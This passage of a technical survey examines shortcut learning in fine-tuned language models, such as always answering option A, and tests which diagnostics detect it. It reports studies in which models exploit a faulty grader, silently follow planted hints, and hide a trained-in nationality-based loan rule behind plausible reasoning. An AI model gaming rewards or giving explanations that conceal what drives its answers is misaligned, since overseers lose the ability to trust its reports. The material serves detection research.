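A developer who can't fix the data could tell the model what to look for. In the 37-feature experiment, the researchers replaced the neutral prompt with one that named a feature, such as an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. In the large majority of contests, this moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature. The model moved away from some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because it had little room to move further towards them. Qwen3.6-27B responded even when the prompt named lying as the feature. Naming a feature hardly changed the probe results, so the instruction seems to change which information the model uses for its answer rather than how it represents the passage.

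The effect may depend on keeping the instruction in the prompt after training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* with 200 examples of a function of two numbers. In every example, the answer was two more than the first number and two less than the second, as in f(13, 17) = 15. On f(17, 5), adding two to the first number gives 19, while subtracting two from the second gives 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without a sentence stating which number to use. The table averages over four versions of that sentence, two for each rule.

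| Training | Rule not stated in the test | Rule stated in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 50% | 48% |
| Rule stated in every training prompt | 50% | 73% |
| Contrastive training | 98% | 95% |

Without any instruction, the model followed the first-number rule 65% of the time and the second-number rule 35%. The average across the two rules is 50%, which is what any model gets if its choice doesn't depend on which rule the developer wants. Stating the intended rule during training left this average unchanged when the test omitted the statement. Stating the rule only in the test didn't raise the average either.

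The contrastive method in the last row uses the statement as part of the loss:

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋).

L₀ is the ordinary loss on an example, L₊ is the loss when the right rule is stated before it, and L₋ is the loss when the wrong rule is stated before it. Training lowers L₀ and L₊ and raises L₋, so the model becomes less likely to give the example's answer when the prompt states the wrong rule. Gao and colleagues say they can't fully explain why this also affects prompts that state no rule.

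When the confound is only partial, an instruction given during training can affect a model's answers even to prompts that omit it. In another of their tasks, a model chose between five diagnoses, and some cases included a suggested diagnosis that was right 70% of the time in training. Telling the model during training to treat suggestions as hypotheses raised its accuracy on cases with misleading suggestions from 37.0% to 43.7%, although the test prompts omitted the instruction. But an instruction that described both the right principle and the wrong one lowered accuracy to 20.7%.

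Without further training, Si and colleagues gave two GPT-3 models 16 ambiguous examples in the prompt and asked them to label a new one. When the examples were positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, GPT-3 classified by sentiment 92.4% of the time. Adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic" cut this to 1.1%.

That was a favourable case. Across all the tasks, an instruction to use a feature other than the dataset's standard label raised agreement with that feature by 24.2 percentage points in the model trained to follow instructions, but lowered it by 2.4 points in the original GPT-3. Changing half the examples to conflict items raised agreement by 21.1 and 18.6 points respectively. Meaningful label words worked very well for some features but not for others. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, replacing "1" and "0" with the names of genres increased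 reliance on genre by up to 67 points, but labels describing length didn't increase reliance on length. These are old models, but a newer result is similar. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), Llama-70B wrongly inferred drug use in 66.2% of cases that mentioned alcohol, and a warning in the prompt not to assume drug use reduced this to 40.7%.

Examples in a prompt and examples in training seem to favour similar features. When the 37-feature experiment was repeated with confounded examples in the prompt instead of in training, the ranking over 32 pairs correlated with the fine-tuning ranking at about 0.63, with margins about six times smaller. But an instruction in the prompt acts on the answer directly, whereas an instruction during training has to change what the model learns, and Gao and colleagues' results show that it may fail to do so.

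### When the rival is a fixed output

"Say A" isn't a feature of the text. The two-by-two design needs two labels, but the baker's file has only one, so it fills a single cell, in which the correct number is at A and the label is A.

The log-odds measure also does not detect a constant answer. Suppose a model favours language by m nats and has a flat bonus of b nats for the label X. The log-odds in favour of language are m + b on Spanish prose, where language indicates X, and m − b on English code, where language indicates Y. The average is m, because b cancels. A model that always answers X has a large b and an m of zero, so it gets the same score as a model that weighs the two features equally. We therefore cannot tell from any of the 37 strengths how strong a constant answer is.

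In the same experiment, when two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the training runs ended with a model that gave the same label to nearly every passage. The labels were balanced, so this constant answer was no more accurate than chance. If a model can learn a constant answer even when the data don't reward it, a constant should be a strong candidate when it is always right. This fits the early learning of constants that Rubruck and colleagues observed. However, these were failed training runs, so they may be weak evidence about successful ones.

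A model may also already be able to follow the intended rule before training. Neither Spanish nor code has anything to do with the label X at that point, so the model has to learn either connection from scratch. But a model that can do arithmetic already knows how to pick the option that shows 34, so only the constant answer is new to it. That may be why the larger Qwen2.5 models were less prone to adopt the constant, whereas model size had relatively little effect on which feature won the feature contests.

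Naming the intended rule is less promising here. Every training prompt already states the task, such as working out how many rolls the baker has left, yet many of Mishra and colleagues' models still learned to answer A. The contrastive method could strengthen this tendency, because making A more likely regardless of the prompt lowers L₀ and L₊ as well as L₋. If the model gives A the same probability in all three versions, the total push towards A is 1 + λ(1 − γ) times that of ordinary training. Gao and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and λ to at most 1, so the method could nearly double the push towards the constant answer.

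Counterexamples are easier to reason about. If a share e of the questions have their correct option at B, C or D, equally often, the best a model can do without reading them is to give A a probability of 1 − e. The loss that remains is

−(1 − e) ln(1 − e) − e ln(e/3),

and only the intended rule, or memorising the exceptions, can remove it.

| Share of exceptions | Remaining loss per question |
|---|---|
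| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.43 |
| 75% (fully shuffled) | 1.39 |

With 25 exceptions among 1,266 questions, the remaining loss totals about 150 nats over the whole file. In a file ten times as large with the same 25 exceptions, it would be about 208. The total depends much more on the number of exceptions than on their share, as the dose did in the 37-feature experiment. This calculation shows that learning the arithmetic would reduce the loss, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Twenty-five exceptions are also few enough to memorise. Under GRPO, exceptions should help more if they appear before the habit has formed, for the same reason that retraining can stall.

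The results apply more directly when the constant answer is a concept, such as the riskier of two bets. This is because the alternatives to it are then features of the text, and a developer can measure how strong those features are.

The missing experiment for a constant letter is to train the same model on several confounded datasets, such as arithmetic, history and spelling, each with the correct option always at A. Researchers would measure the margin ln p(A) − ln p(gold) on conflict items and compare it with the same margin in an unconfounded arm. If a single strength for "say A" predicted the results across subjects, developers could estimate in advance which skills a constant label would override. Mishra and colleagues trained on only one subject, so their data can't show whether it does. They also used reinforcement learning, while the 37 strengths come from supervised training.

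## Standard shortcut diagnostics applied to a constant label

Researchers developed most standard shortcut-finding tools using datasets with several labels. These tools typically look for a feature of the input, such as the word "not", that appears with one label more often than with the others. The baker's file has only one label, so several tools either find nothing or flag every word, but the crudest one finds the problem immediately.

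### Checks on the data

The simplest check is to count the labels. All 1,000 labels in the baker's file are A, so counting them reveals the confound before training. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) calls the best constant answer the *majority-class baseline*, and it scores 100% on this file.

A count reveals a constant answer only if the developer counts the right thing. The numbers behind the letters (such as 34) vary from question to question, so a count of the answer texts would not show that the letter is always the same. A count of letters would miss the file of gambles in which the answer is always the riskier bet.

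Published datasets can have nearly constant labels. Several benchmarks test the ability to identify which step caused an AI agent's run to fail. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that when replay could confirm a decisive step in few of the failures, the labelled step was almost always the point where the agent gave up, so answering "the last step" every time was almost always correct.

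A constant answer can look good on one metric and poor on another. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested the rule "blame every agent" on a benchmark for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault. The rule scored 49.2% on micro-F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. But it named exactly the right agents in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

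A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier trained on only part of each example. If it does well, the hidden part wasn't necessary for a good score. The method comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) hid the premise in ten datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a simple word-based classifier labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly without the premise, although the most common label made up only 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, for instance by using negations to write contradictions.

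With multiple-choice questions, the tester hides the question and shows only the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) did this with 12 language models, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models often worked out what the missing question must have been, so a high score wasn't always a sign of bad data. When a model's reasoning on ARC included such a guess, the guess matched the real question in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it didn't.

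On the baker's file, a classifier trained on the options alone scores 100%, and so does one trained on blank pages. A partial-input baseline should be judged by its lead over the majority-class baseline. Here that lead is zero, so hiding the question shows nothing beyond what counting the labels would. A low partial-input score wouldn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hid each label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither sentence alone revealed the label, but a model that read both could score 100% without inference.

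Other data checks rank individual words. Gururangan's group used pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ],

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would predict. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ShortcutLens*, instead measure a pattern's *productivity*, the share of the examples containing it that have its most common label. If every label is A, p(label) is 1 and p(word, label) equals p(word), so every word has a PMI of 0. Every word also has a productivity of 100%. "Baker", "rolls" and "the" all look harmless on one measure and perfectly predictive on the other.

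### An available shortcut and one that a model uses

These checks look only at the training data, so they return the same result for every model trained on it. Those models can still differ, as they did for Mishra and colleagues.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this distinction by taking examples that a model could label from one part alone and editing the other part by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the unedited part would keep giving the old label. On 600 edited examples, a RoBERTa model trained on the full input gave the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change. The exception was changing "neutral" to "follows", where it gave the new label in only 42% of cases. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*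 (2023) later covered more tasks and found that full-input models may still rely on partial cues, depending on the task and the data.

Xu and Gao give the clearest recent example. They used 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with one error that the benchmark's makers had injected. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so always picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had not trained on these runs, found it 58.8% of the time. Small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored 99.7% to 100%.

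They then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text. GPT-4.1 lost 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, but the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99. The cue was available to every model, but only the fine-tuned ones depended heavily on it. At most 26 of 310 answers from any one fine-tuned model moved to the new last step. Most of the wrong answers were other steps in the run, so a tester counting only the answers that moved with the cue would have missed the dependence.

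### Checks on the model

A *challenge set* consists of test items on which a known shortcut fails. Gururangan's group built one from the test items that their premise-blind classifier got wrong. DIIN, one of the strongest models they tested, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items (those the classifier got right) and 72.7% on the hard ones (those it got wrong). Some of that gap may come from items that are hard for other reasons.

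Later models do better on some challenge sets. HANS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words, whether or not one sentence follows from the other, and random guessing scores 50%. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) found that after ordinary training, BERT scored about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74%.

The same method fails on the baker's file because the constant answer gets no item wrong, so the hard subset is empty. The agent runs have nearly the same problem, as the rule about the last step with reasoning fails on only one of 311 runs. The tester therefore has to make conflict items, and a challenge set of such items detects the shortcut very well.

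*Contrast sets* and *counterfactually edited pairs* change an existing item slightly so that the right answer changes. Both date from 2020, and Srikanth and Rudinger's edits work the same way. For example, changing the number of rolls sold in the baker's question from 50 to 60 leaves 24 rolls, so the right answer moves from A to D while the options stay the same. A model that does the arithmetic changes its answer, while one that always answers A does not. Unlike shuffling, this edit can't confuse the model with an unfamiliar list of options.

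A test that edits the question can detect a constant answer only if the edit changes the correct answer. Many robustness tests only reword the question and check that the answer stays the same, so a model that always says A passes them.

*Cross-dataset transfer* tests a model on a dataset that someone else collected for the same task. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned a model to detect fake news in Urdu. In its training corpus, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. On a second corpus, half of which was real news, the model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake. Haroon found this by counting the predicted labels. This is also the right check for an always-A model, because a drop in accuracy might only mean that the new questions are harder.

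But the fake-news model had probably not learned a constant answer. Articles in the second corpus averaged 160 to 170 words whether they were real or fake, so the rule "long articles are fake" would label nearly all of them fake. A model that gives one answer to everything in a new dataset may be following a feature that doesn't vary there. Transfer also can't expose a constant answer of A if the correct answers in the second dataset are at A too.

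*Content-free inputs* come from work on prompting, where researchers estimate a model's preference for an answer so that they can correct for it. The tester replaces the question with a placeholder and gives every option the same text, much as Khan and L did. If A's logit has a flat bonus of 5, the model picks A with 98% probability, since e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) = 0.98. With a bonus of 2, it picks A with 71% probability, although that bonus is too small to outweigh an arithmetic lead of 3.5 on a real question. The test is therefore sensitive to the bonus but exaggerates its effect on ordinary answers. The tester also needs the unconfounded arm for comparison.

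*Feature attribution* estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the output. Many versions divide up the difference between the model's score on the real input and its score on a blank one. Suppose a model has a bonus of 5 for A, and the arithmetic in a baker's question adds 3.5. A's logit is 8.5 on the real question and 5 on the blank one, so the method divides 3.5 among the words, presumably giving most of it to the numbers 6, 14 and 50. The bonus, which decides the answer on conflict items, cancels out, so the model would appear to a developer to rely on the arithmetic. If the bonus depends on something in the prompt, such as the list of four options, attribution could reveal it, but only if the blank input leaves that out.

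### Worst-group accuracy and reweighting

An average can hide a group of examples on which a model does poorly. On another of Xu and Gao's benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that reads one step at a time both located 50.3% of failures. The classifier located 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. *Worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 20.0% for the classifier and 48.1% for GPT-4.1.

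To find shortcuts, researchers usually form the groups by combining a feature with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, with 16 groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments mentioning each of eight identities. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 59.0%.

Group reweighting tries to close this gap by giving rare groups more influence on training. If a dataset has N examples in G groups and group g has n(g) of them, each example in that group gets the weight

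w(g) = N / (G × n(g)),

so every group has the same total weight. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the model's last layer, on groups of equal size. With groups that Ravuru and Srivastava had found automatically, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 71.8%, and the average fell only to 91.0%.

The table groups the baker's file by gold letter. The last column assumes a shuffled test set.

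| Gold letter | Training questions | Weight per question | Test accuracy of a model that always says A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.25 | 100% |
| B | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| C | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| D | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Worst-group accuracy works well as a measure here, because it falls to 0% once the test set has questions in every group. Reweighting can't repair the training, because three of the four groups have no questions to give weight to. For any choice of weights wᵢ on the 1,000 questions, the loss is

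Σ wᵢ × (−log p(A | questionᵢ)),

and a model that always says A still brings it to zero. Group DRO has only one group to choose from, so it amounts to ordinary training. Deep feature reweighting would cut every group to the size of the smallest, which is zero.

Some methods don't use groups and instead give more weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. In the baker's file, those are the questions on which the model has not yet learned to answer A, so the extra weight would further reinforce that answer.

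A few exceptions make reweighting possible again. If the correct option were at B for ten questions, C for ten, D for ten and A for the other 970, each exception would be weighted 97 times as heavily as an ordinary question. A model that ignored the questions could then do no better than guess evenly among the letters. But thirty questions are few enough to memorise, so it would be safer to shuffle the options in all 1,000.

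### Automated methods from 2026

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published a pipeline that looks for shortcuts without needing a person to guess them first. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes candidate cues, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", each written as a short program that returns true or false. The pipeline keeps cues that occur with a particular label more often than chance would predict, and repeats that test on held-out data. It then checks whether the trained classifier still favours the associated label when the cue is present but the correct label is different. Finally, another language model edits the cue out of real examples while preserving their meaning, and the pipeline measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

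On MNLI, an inference dataset, the pipeline selected ten cues and confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One cue raised the odds of its label about tenfold, yet neither model relied on it, which is further evidence that models don't always use the cues available to them. In film reviews, where words like "wonderful" predict the label because they express the opinion the model has to judge, the pipeline tested 13 cues and confirmed reliance on none.

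The method needs labels that vary. Every label in the baker's file is A, so no cue can occur with A more often than chance predicts. The pipeline would stop at its statistical filter with an empty list, which a developer could mistake for a clean result. Shuffled data wouldn't help much, because the next check compares how often the classifier gives a label with and without the cue. For a classifier that always outputs A, both rates are 100%, so no cue would pass. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't detect class imbalance.

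In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined when a model settles on its answer. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each step, forced it to answer, and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Low entropy early on means that the model has committed to an answer before working it out. They summarised each answer by the area under its confidence curve and flagged answers whose area exceeded a threshold.

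The test closest to a constant label used models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems whose number in the list was also the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score separated answers that used the shortcut from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing the score took 0.35 seconds per question, compared with 3.8 seconds for a method that samples eight answers at each step. Detection was harder when a model had only begun to use the shortcut.

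This method requires access to token probabilities, written reasoning and a set of known shortcut answers for choosing the threshold, but not variation in the training labels. Zhang and colleagues identified the shortcut answers by removing the hint and checking whether the answer became wrong. For the baker's file, the equivalent is to move the correct option. They did not test a constant label, but the method should work on a model that gives A a probability of 99% before it starts to reason. The entropy would be about 0.07 nats if the other three letters shared the rest equally, compared with 1.39 if all four were equally likely.

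A good model could also be confident early because the question is easy. Mishra and colleagues' models might also be confident early because both arms practised answering before reasoning. High early confidence would therefore be evidence only where it exceeds the unconfounded arm's. Entropy also doesn't show which letter the model has settled on, so the tester should record the letter too.

A method from May 2026 tries to remove a shortcut during fine-tuning without anyone having to name it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, first train a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way. At each place where the adapter changes the model, they find the strongest single direction of change, described by two vectors u and v. They then discard the adapter and train a new one, removing that direction from every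 gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

The idea is that a shortcut pushes every example the same way, while a complex task pushes different examples in different ways. Apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, the overlap between the direction the method finds and the true shortcut is provably at least 1 − 2m/(a√r), where a and m are the average strengths of the shortcut's and the task's pushes, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the shortcut's push is ten times as strong and the task has 16 directions, the bound is 0.95. If the pushes are equally strong and the task has four directions, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

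The method reduced side effects of fine-tuning in two tests. In the first, a coding model that had learned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions. The method cut this to zero, while the model's score on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In the second, fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts had moved a model's answers on other political topics to the right, and the method reduced that shift by more than half.

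Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method needs no labels for the shortcut and no variation in the correct answers. A constant label fits one of its assumptions unusually well, since every example raises A's logit. But in the baker's file, anything the model learns from the arithmetic also has to come out as an A, so the effects of learning the task may not be spread out enough for the method to distinguish them from those of the shortcut. The second round of training also still rewards A on every question, so the model might learn the habit along another direction. In the insecure-code experiment, this seems to have happened to a variant that used labels to help find the direction: misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. With the original method, they stayed at zero through three passes. If the method did block the constant answer, a model that could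 already do the arithmetic might keep doing it, which would be a good result. Nobody has reported trying the method on a constant label.

The table sums up how each diagnostic fares on a model fine-tuned on the baker's file.

| Diagnostic | What it needs | Does it detect the constant-label shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Label count, majority-class baseline | the labels | shows at once that it is available, not that the model uses it |
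| Partial-input baseline | varied labels | no, it only ties with the majority-class baseline |
| Word statistics | varied labels | no, every word gets the same score |
| Challenge set | items with the correct option away from A | yes, but the tester has to make the items |
| Contrast sets, edited pairs | edits that change the correct option | yes |
| Cross-dataset transfer | a second dataset with varied answers | yes, if the tester counts the predicted letters, though other shortcuts can look the same |
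| Content-free inputs | an unconfounded arm for comparison | detects a preference for A but exaggerates its effect |
| Feature attribution | usually access to the model's internals | no, unless something in the prompt triggers the bonus |
| Worst-group accuracy | test questions with the correct option at every letter | yes |
| Group reweighting | training questions with the correct option at every letter | a repair, impossible here |
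| Ravuru and Srivastava's cue discovery | varied labels | no, it returns an empty list |
| Zhang and colleagues' early-confidence score | written reasoning, token probabilities, a tuned threshold | probably, but untested |
| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' gradient projection | a complex task and one dominant shortcut direction | a repair, untested here |

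## Whether the reasoning shown with an answer reveals the shortcut

A developer who suspects that a model always answers A could read the reasoning it writes before answering, called its *chain of thought*. This would be an easy way to find the shortcut if models reliably described what drives their answers, and many researchers assume that they do. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought base a central claim on this assumption.

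An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what caused the answer. Barez and colleagues add that it must include all the important causes and correctly describe how they relate, though it needn't cover every internal calculation. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. "I picked A because the answer is always A" can be a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. If a model correctly multiplies 6 by 14 and subtracts 50 in its explanation, but picks A only because it always does, the explanation is unfaithful even when A is right.

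To test faithfulness, researchers change the suspected cause of an answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the cause. If the answer doesn't change, there was no effect to mention, so an explanation that omits the cause doesn't show whether the model is faithful.

### Worked examples that all have the same answer

A prompt can include a few solved questions before the real one. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that the language model GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among such examples. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used this tendency to test models' explanations. They reordered the options in the solved examples so that the correct one was always A, then asked a new question. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models wrote reasoning that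 justified A. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. The often-quoted drop in accuracy from Turpin and colleagues' work, "as much as 36%", is a maximum and not necessarily the loss from always-A examples.

Chua and colleagues tried the same examples on a later version of GPT-3.5 and found too little bias to measure. But the model was biased when they put a black square next to the correct option in every example and next to a wrong option in the real question. It gave the marked wrong answer 64% of the time, compared with 12.5% without any planted cue, and none of the 55 explanations they read for such answers mentioned the squares. Checking the logic wouldn't have helped much either, since across all their cues, 27% of the model's explanations on MMLU questions argued coherently for the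 planted wrong answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and a different letter. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 three worked examples with the correct option always at B, followed by one of 100 medical exam questions whose correct option was elsewhere. The acknowledgement rate was 0% for all three models. However, they wrongly picked B on only 1% or 2% of the questions, and all three scored slightly higher than with ordinary examples. The pattern had almost no influence on their answers, so the 0% isn't evidence of unfaithful explanations.

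A more direct cue gave a very different result on the same questions. When the prompt contained a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of its explanations, and the other two never did. (These rates come from a search for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may miss subtler acknowledgements.)

The newer models may have ignored the position of the answers because they could solve the questions. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) removed that possibility by using 1,000 questions made of random words, with a "correct" answer chosen at random. Each model saw five worked examples, with the correct answer in the same position in all five and in the real question. Guessing would score 25%, but no model averaged below 40%, and some scored above 95%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS openly referred to the answers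 in the examples. Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without doing so, and Gemma-3-27B exploited the pattern only some of the time. So two models can use the same shortcut even if only one of them mentions it.

Some of the effect may remain even when a model can solve the questions, though. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) ran a similar test on real computer science questions, where the favoured option was always wrong. Smaller models' performance changed significantly, and larger models still showed some effect.

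### A lending rule that the model never stated

In all these tests, the shortcut was in the prompt. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained one into the weights instead. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to read a description of a loan applicant, write out its reasoning, and recommend approval or rejection. They rewarded approval for every Canadian and rejection for every American, regardless of their finances. The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations matched the rule about 99.5% of the time.

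The model never gave nationality as a reason. "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually in a recap of the application, so searching for those words alone would have been misleading.

One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator who earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. When the description said he was Canadian, the model wrote that the shortfall was too small to be a major concern and approved the loan. When it said he was American, the model gave the shortfall as $1,190 (it is $1,090), called the risk of default relatively high, and rejected him. Either explanation could pass for an ordinary judgement, so a reader would have to compare the two to see that nationality made the difference.

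The correctness reward depended on the recommendation, so the model didn't gain by stating the rule. An explanation that cited nationality scored no higher than one that cited income. GRPO also can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, and this model didn't justify loan recommendations by nationality before training. The same should apply to the baker's dataset, where "the answer is always A" would score no higher than a correct calculation.

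Nationality is an awkward reason to give for a loan decision, so the researchers also tested more defensible criteria, such as education and occupation. The model learned nearly all of these rules, but how often it cited the relevant attribute as a reason changed only modestly. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because it's hard to judge whether an explanation really uses an attribute. For example, when the rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income, the model often discussed income but reasoned about it inconsistently across applicants.

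### Does the decision pass through the reasoning?

Reasoning that never mentions a cause may still transmit its influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint can make an explanation incomplete without making it irrelevant to the answer. They separate two routes by which a hint can act. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x′ the prompt with it. Let c and c′ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and let p be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

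direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c), and

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the reasoning it produced is swapped in. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, three small models showed a clear indirect effect even though their reasoning didn't mention the professor.

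The loan researchers ran a version of the direct test on 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the prompt, left the reasoning unchanged, and had the model produce only a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had based its recommendations on nationality instead of the reasoning, nearly all of them would have changed. The researchers concluded that nationality mostly acts by slanting the reasoning, which then determines the recommendation.

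One critic objected that the 85% shows mediation only in a weak sense. The model may decide as soon as it reads the nationality, write a justification, and then copy the verdict from that justification because this is easier than finding one word in the prompt again. On this view, the reasoning only stores a decision already made. The critic expected the model to rely less on the reasoning after longer or more varied training, because the nationality is the more reliable cue. Another reader pointed out that the reasoning often ends by nearly stating the verdict, for example that the applicant is "likely to repay the loan on time", so the verdict is unlikely to change when all of the reasoning is frozen.

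When the researchers let the model add to the frozen reasoning, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. When they kept only about the first half and let the model write the rest, 37% did. If the first half had not reflected the original nationality, almost none should have stayed the same, so the bias was already partly present. *Thought Branches* (2025) found a similar gradual build-up in models that had received a hint. Those models also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. But a gradual build-up could occur whether the model reasons its way to a biased decision or decides first, since an excuse also becomes more committed as it gets longer. The 85% figure doesn't distinguish between these two explanations either.

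A bare answer seems to influence a model's reasoning later than a misleading argument does. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one of two false cues to medical questions, either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. They then took reasoning that had led to the wrong option without mentioning the cue, cut it off at various points, and attached the beginning to the same question without the cue. When the reasoning had been produced with the clinical claim, it typically took the first 35% of it for the model to give the wrong option half the time. When it had been produced with the bare assertion, it took the first 72%. The comparison used 20 pieces of reasoning per cue from one model and did not control for how late a model normally commits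 to an answer.

In the juice-box example, the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning because the shortcut affects the answer directly. Researchers could test for this more generally by giving the confounded arm's reasoning to the model from the unconfounded arm. If that model then picks the correct option, the shortcut wasn't in the reasoning.

A reader can also detect decoupling because the number and the letter disagree, though only on conflict items. The loan model showed no such disagreement between its reasoning and its recommendation.

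### A cue in the prompt and a policy in the weights

Anyone who reads a prompt full of always-A examples can see the pattern, and a tester can remove it by shuffling them. A model fine-tuned on the baker's dataset needs no such examples because its tendency to answer A is in its weights, so the prompt contains nothing for it to quote. To reveal the shortcut, the model would have to describe a habit it acquired in training, which is a different task from reporting a hint in the prompt. The loan rule is an intermediate case because the rule was in the weights but its trigger word was in the prompt.

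| Test | Where the shortcut was | Did it move the answers? | Did the model disclose it? | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-A examples, 2023 | prompt | often | never | these older models could follow a visible pattern silently |
| Always-B medical examples | prompt | hardly at all | never | the models resisted the cue; nothing about faithfulness |
| Wrong hints on medical questions | prompt | in most cases | Claude in 51% of explanations, the others never | even an explicit cue can go unmentioned |
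| Nonsense questions | prompt | yes, to varying degrees | GPT-OSS did, Qwen3-8B did not | disclosure depends on the model |
| Loans by nationality | weights, with a trigger in the prompt | almost always | never as a reason | a model can learn a rule completely without stating it |

Zhang and colleagues tested a case with no trigger in the prompt. They trained models on mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. They then used GPT-4o to judge from the reasoning which answers exploited the fault. On Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.60, where 1 means flagging every shortcut and nothing else. That is poor, because flagging every answer would score 0.67 if half of them were shortcuts. The measure of early confidence, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its written reasoning, reached 0.91 on the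 same task.

Different training might make the written reasoning more informative. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models so that the information they need for an answer has to pass through that reasoning. This made shortcuts more visible there, including in arithmetic problems with hints and code repair tasks that a model could cheat on. But this training wouldn't help with a model already fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

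### Is silence evidence against a shortcut?

The absence of a shortcut from an explanation is evidence against its use only if the model is more likely to mention the shortcut when using it. When given the incorrect medical hints, Claude mentioned the hint in 51 explanations and not in the other 49. It followed the hint about 80% of the time in both groups, so whether an explanation left out the hint would not have helped a reader guess whether Claude had followed it.

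Linzmayer and Elhadad found that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a cue, what that omission means depends on the cue. The table gives the range across their three models. The first row covers all 8,627 questions and the second covers a subset of 1,153, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

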